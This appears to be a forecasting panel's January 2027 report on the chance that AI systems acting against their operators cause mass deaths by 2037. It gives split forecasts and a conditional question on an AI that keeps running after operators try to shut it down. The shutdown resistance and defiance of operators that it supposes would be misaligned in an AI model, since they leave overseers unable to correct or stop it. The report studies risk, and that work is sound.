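> In January 2027, the panel forecast whether AI systems acting against their operators' instructions will cause at least 10,000 deaths within any 12 months before 1 January 2037. Three outside judges will decide the answer. Six members put the chance between 0.2% and 3%, and three put it between 10% and 20%. The median is 2%, the mean is 5.8% and the geometric mean of odds is 2.2%.

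| | Six members | Three members |
|---|---|---|
| Individual forecasts | 0.2%, 0.5%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% | 10%, 15%, 20% |
| Group median | 0.75% | 15% |
| Group median, July 2026 | 0.5% | 15% |
| Main reason | Smaller accidents will come first and lead to strict controls | Agents will run vital services before anyone can reliably stop them |
| Chance that, by the end of 2028, investigators confirm that an AI system kept running for a week after its operators tried to shut it down | 10% | 50% |
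| Forecast for 2037 if that happens | 3% | 22% |
| Forecast for 2037 if it does not | 0.5% | 8% |
| Chance of an AI accident costing over $1 billion by the end of 2027 | 10% | 30% |

> The range of 0.2% to 20% runs from the lowest forecast to the highest. It is not a margin of error, and the true chance may lie outside it. All nine members relied largely on the same published tests of AI systems, so the agreement among the six is weaker evidence than six independent opinions would be. The panel has not decided which group is more likely to be right, and anyone quoting one group's forecast should quote the other's as well. Members will forecast again in July 2027, or within a month of a confirmed shutdown failure. The panel's website lists every forecast since 2025 under each member's letter, with scores for the questions that have resolved. The panel will publish the members' names in 2037.
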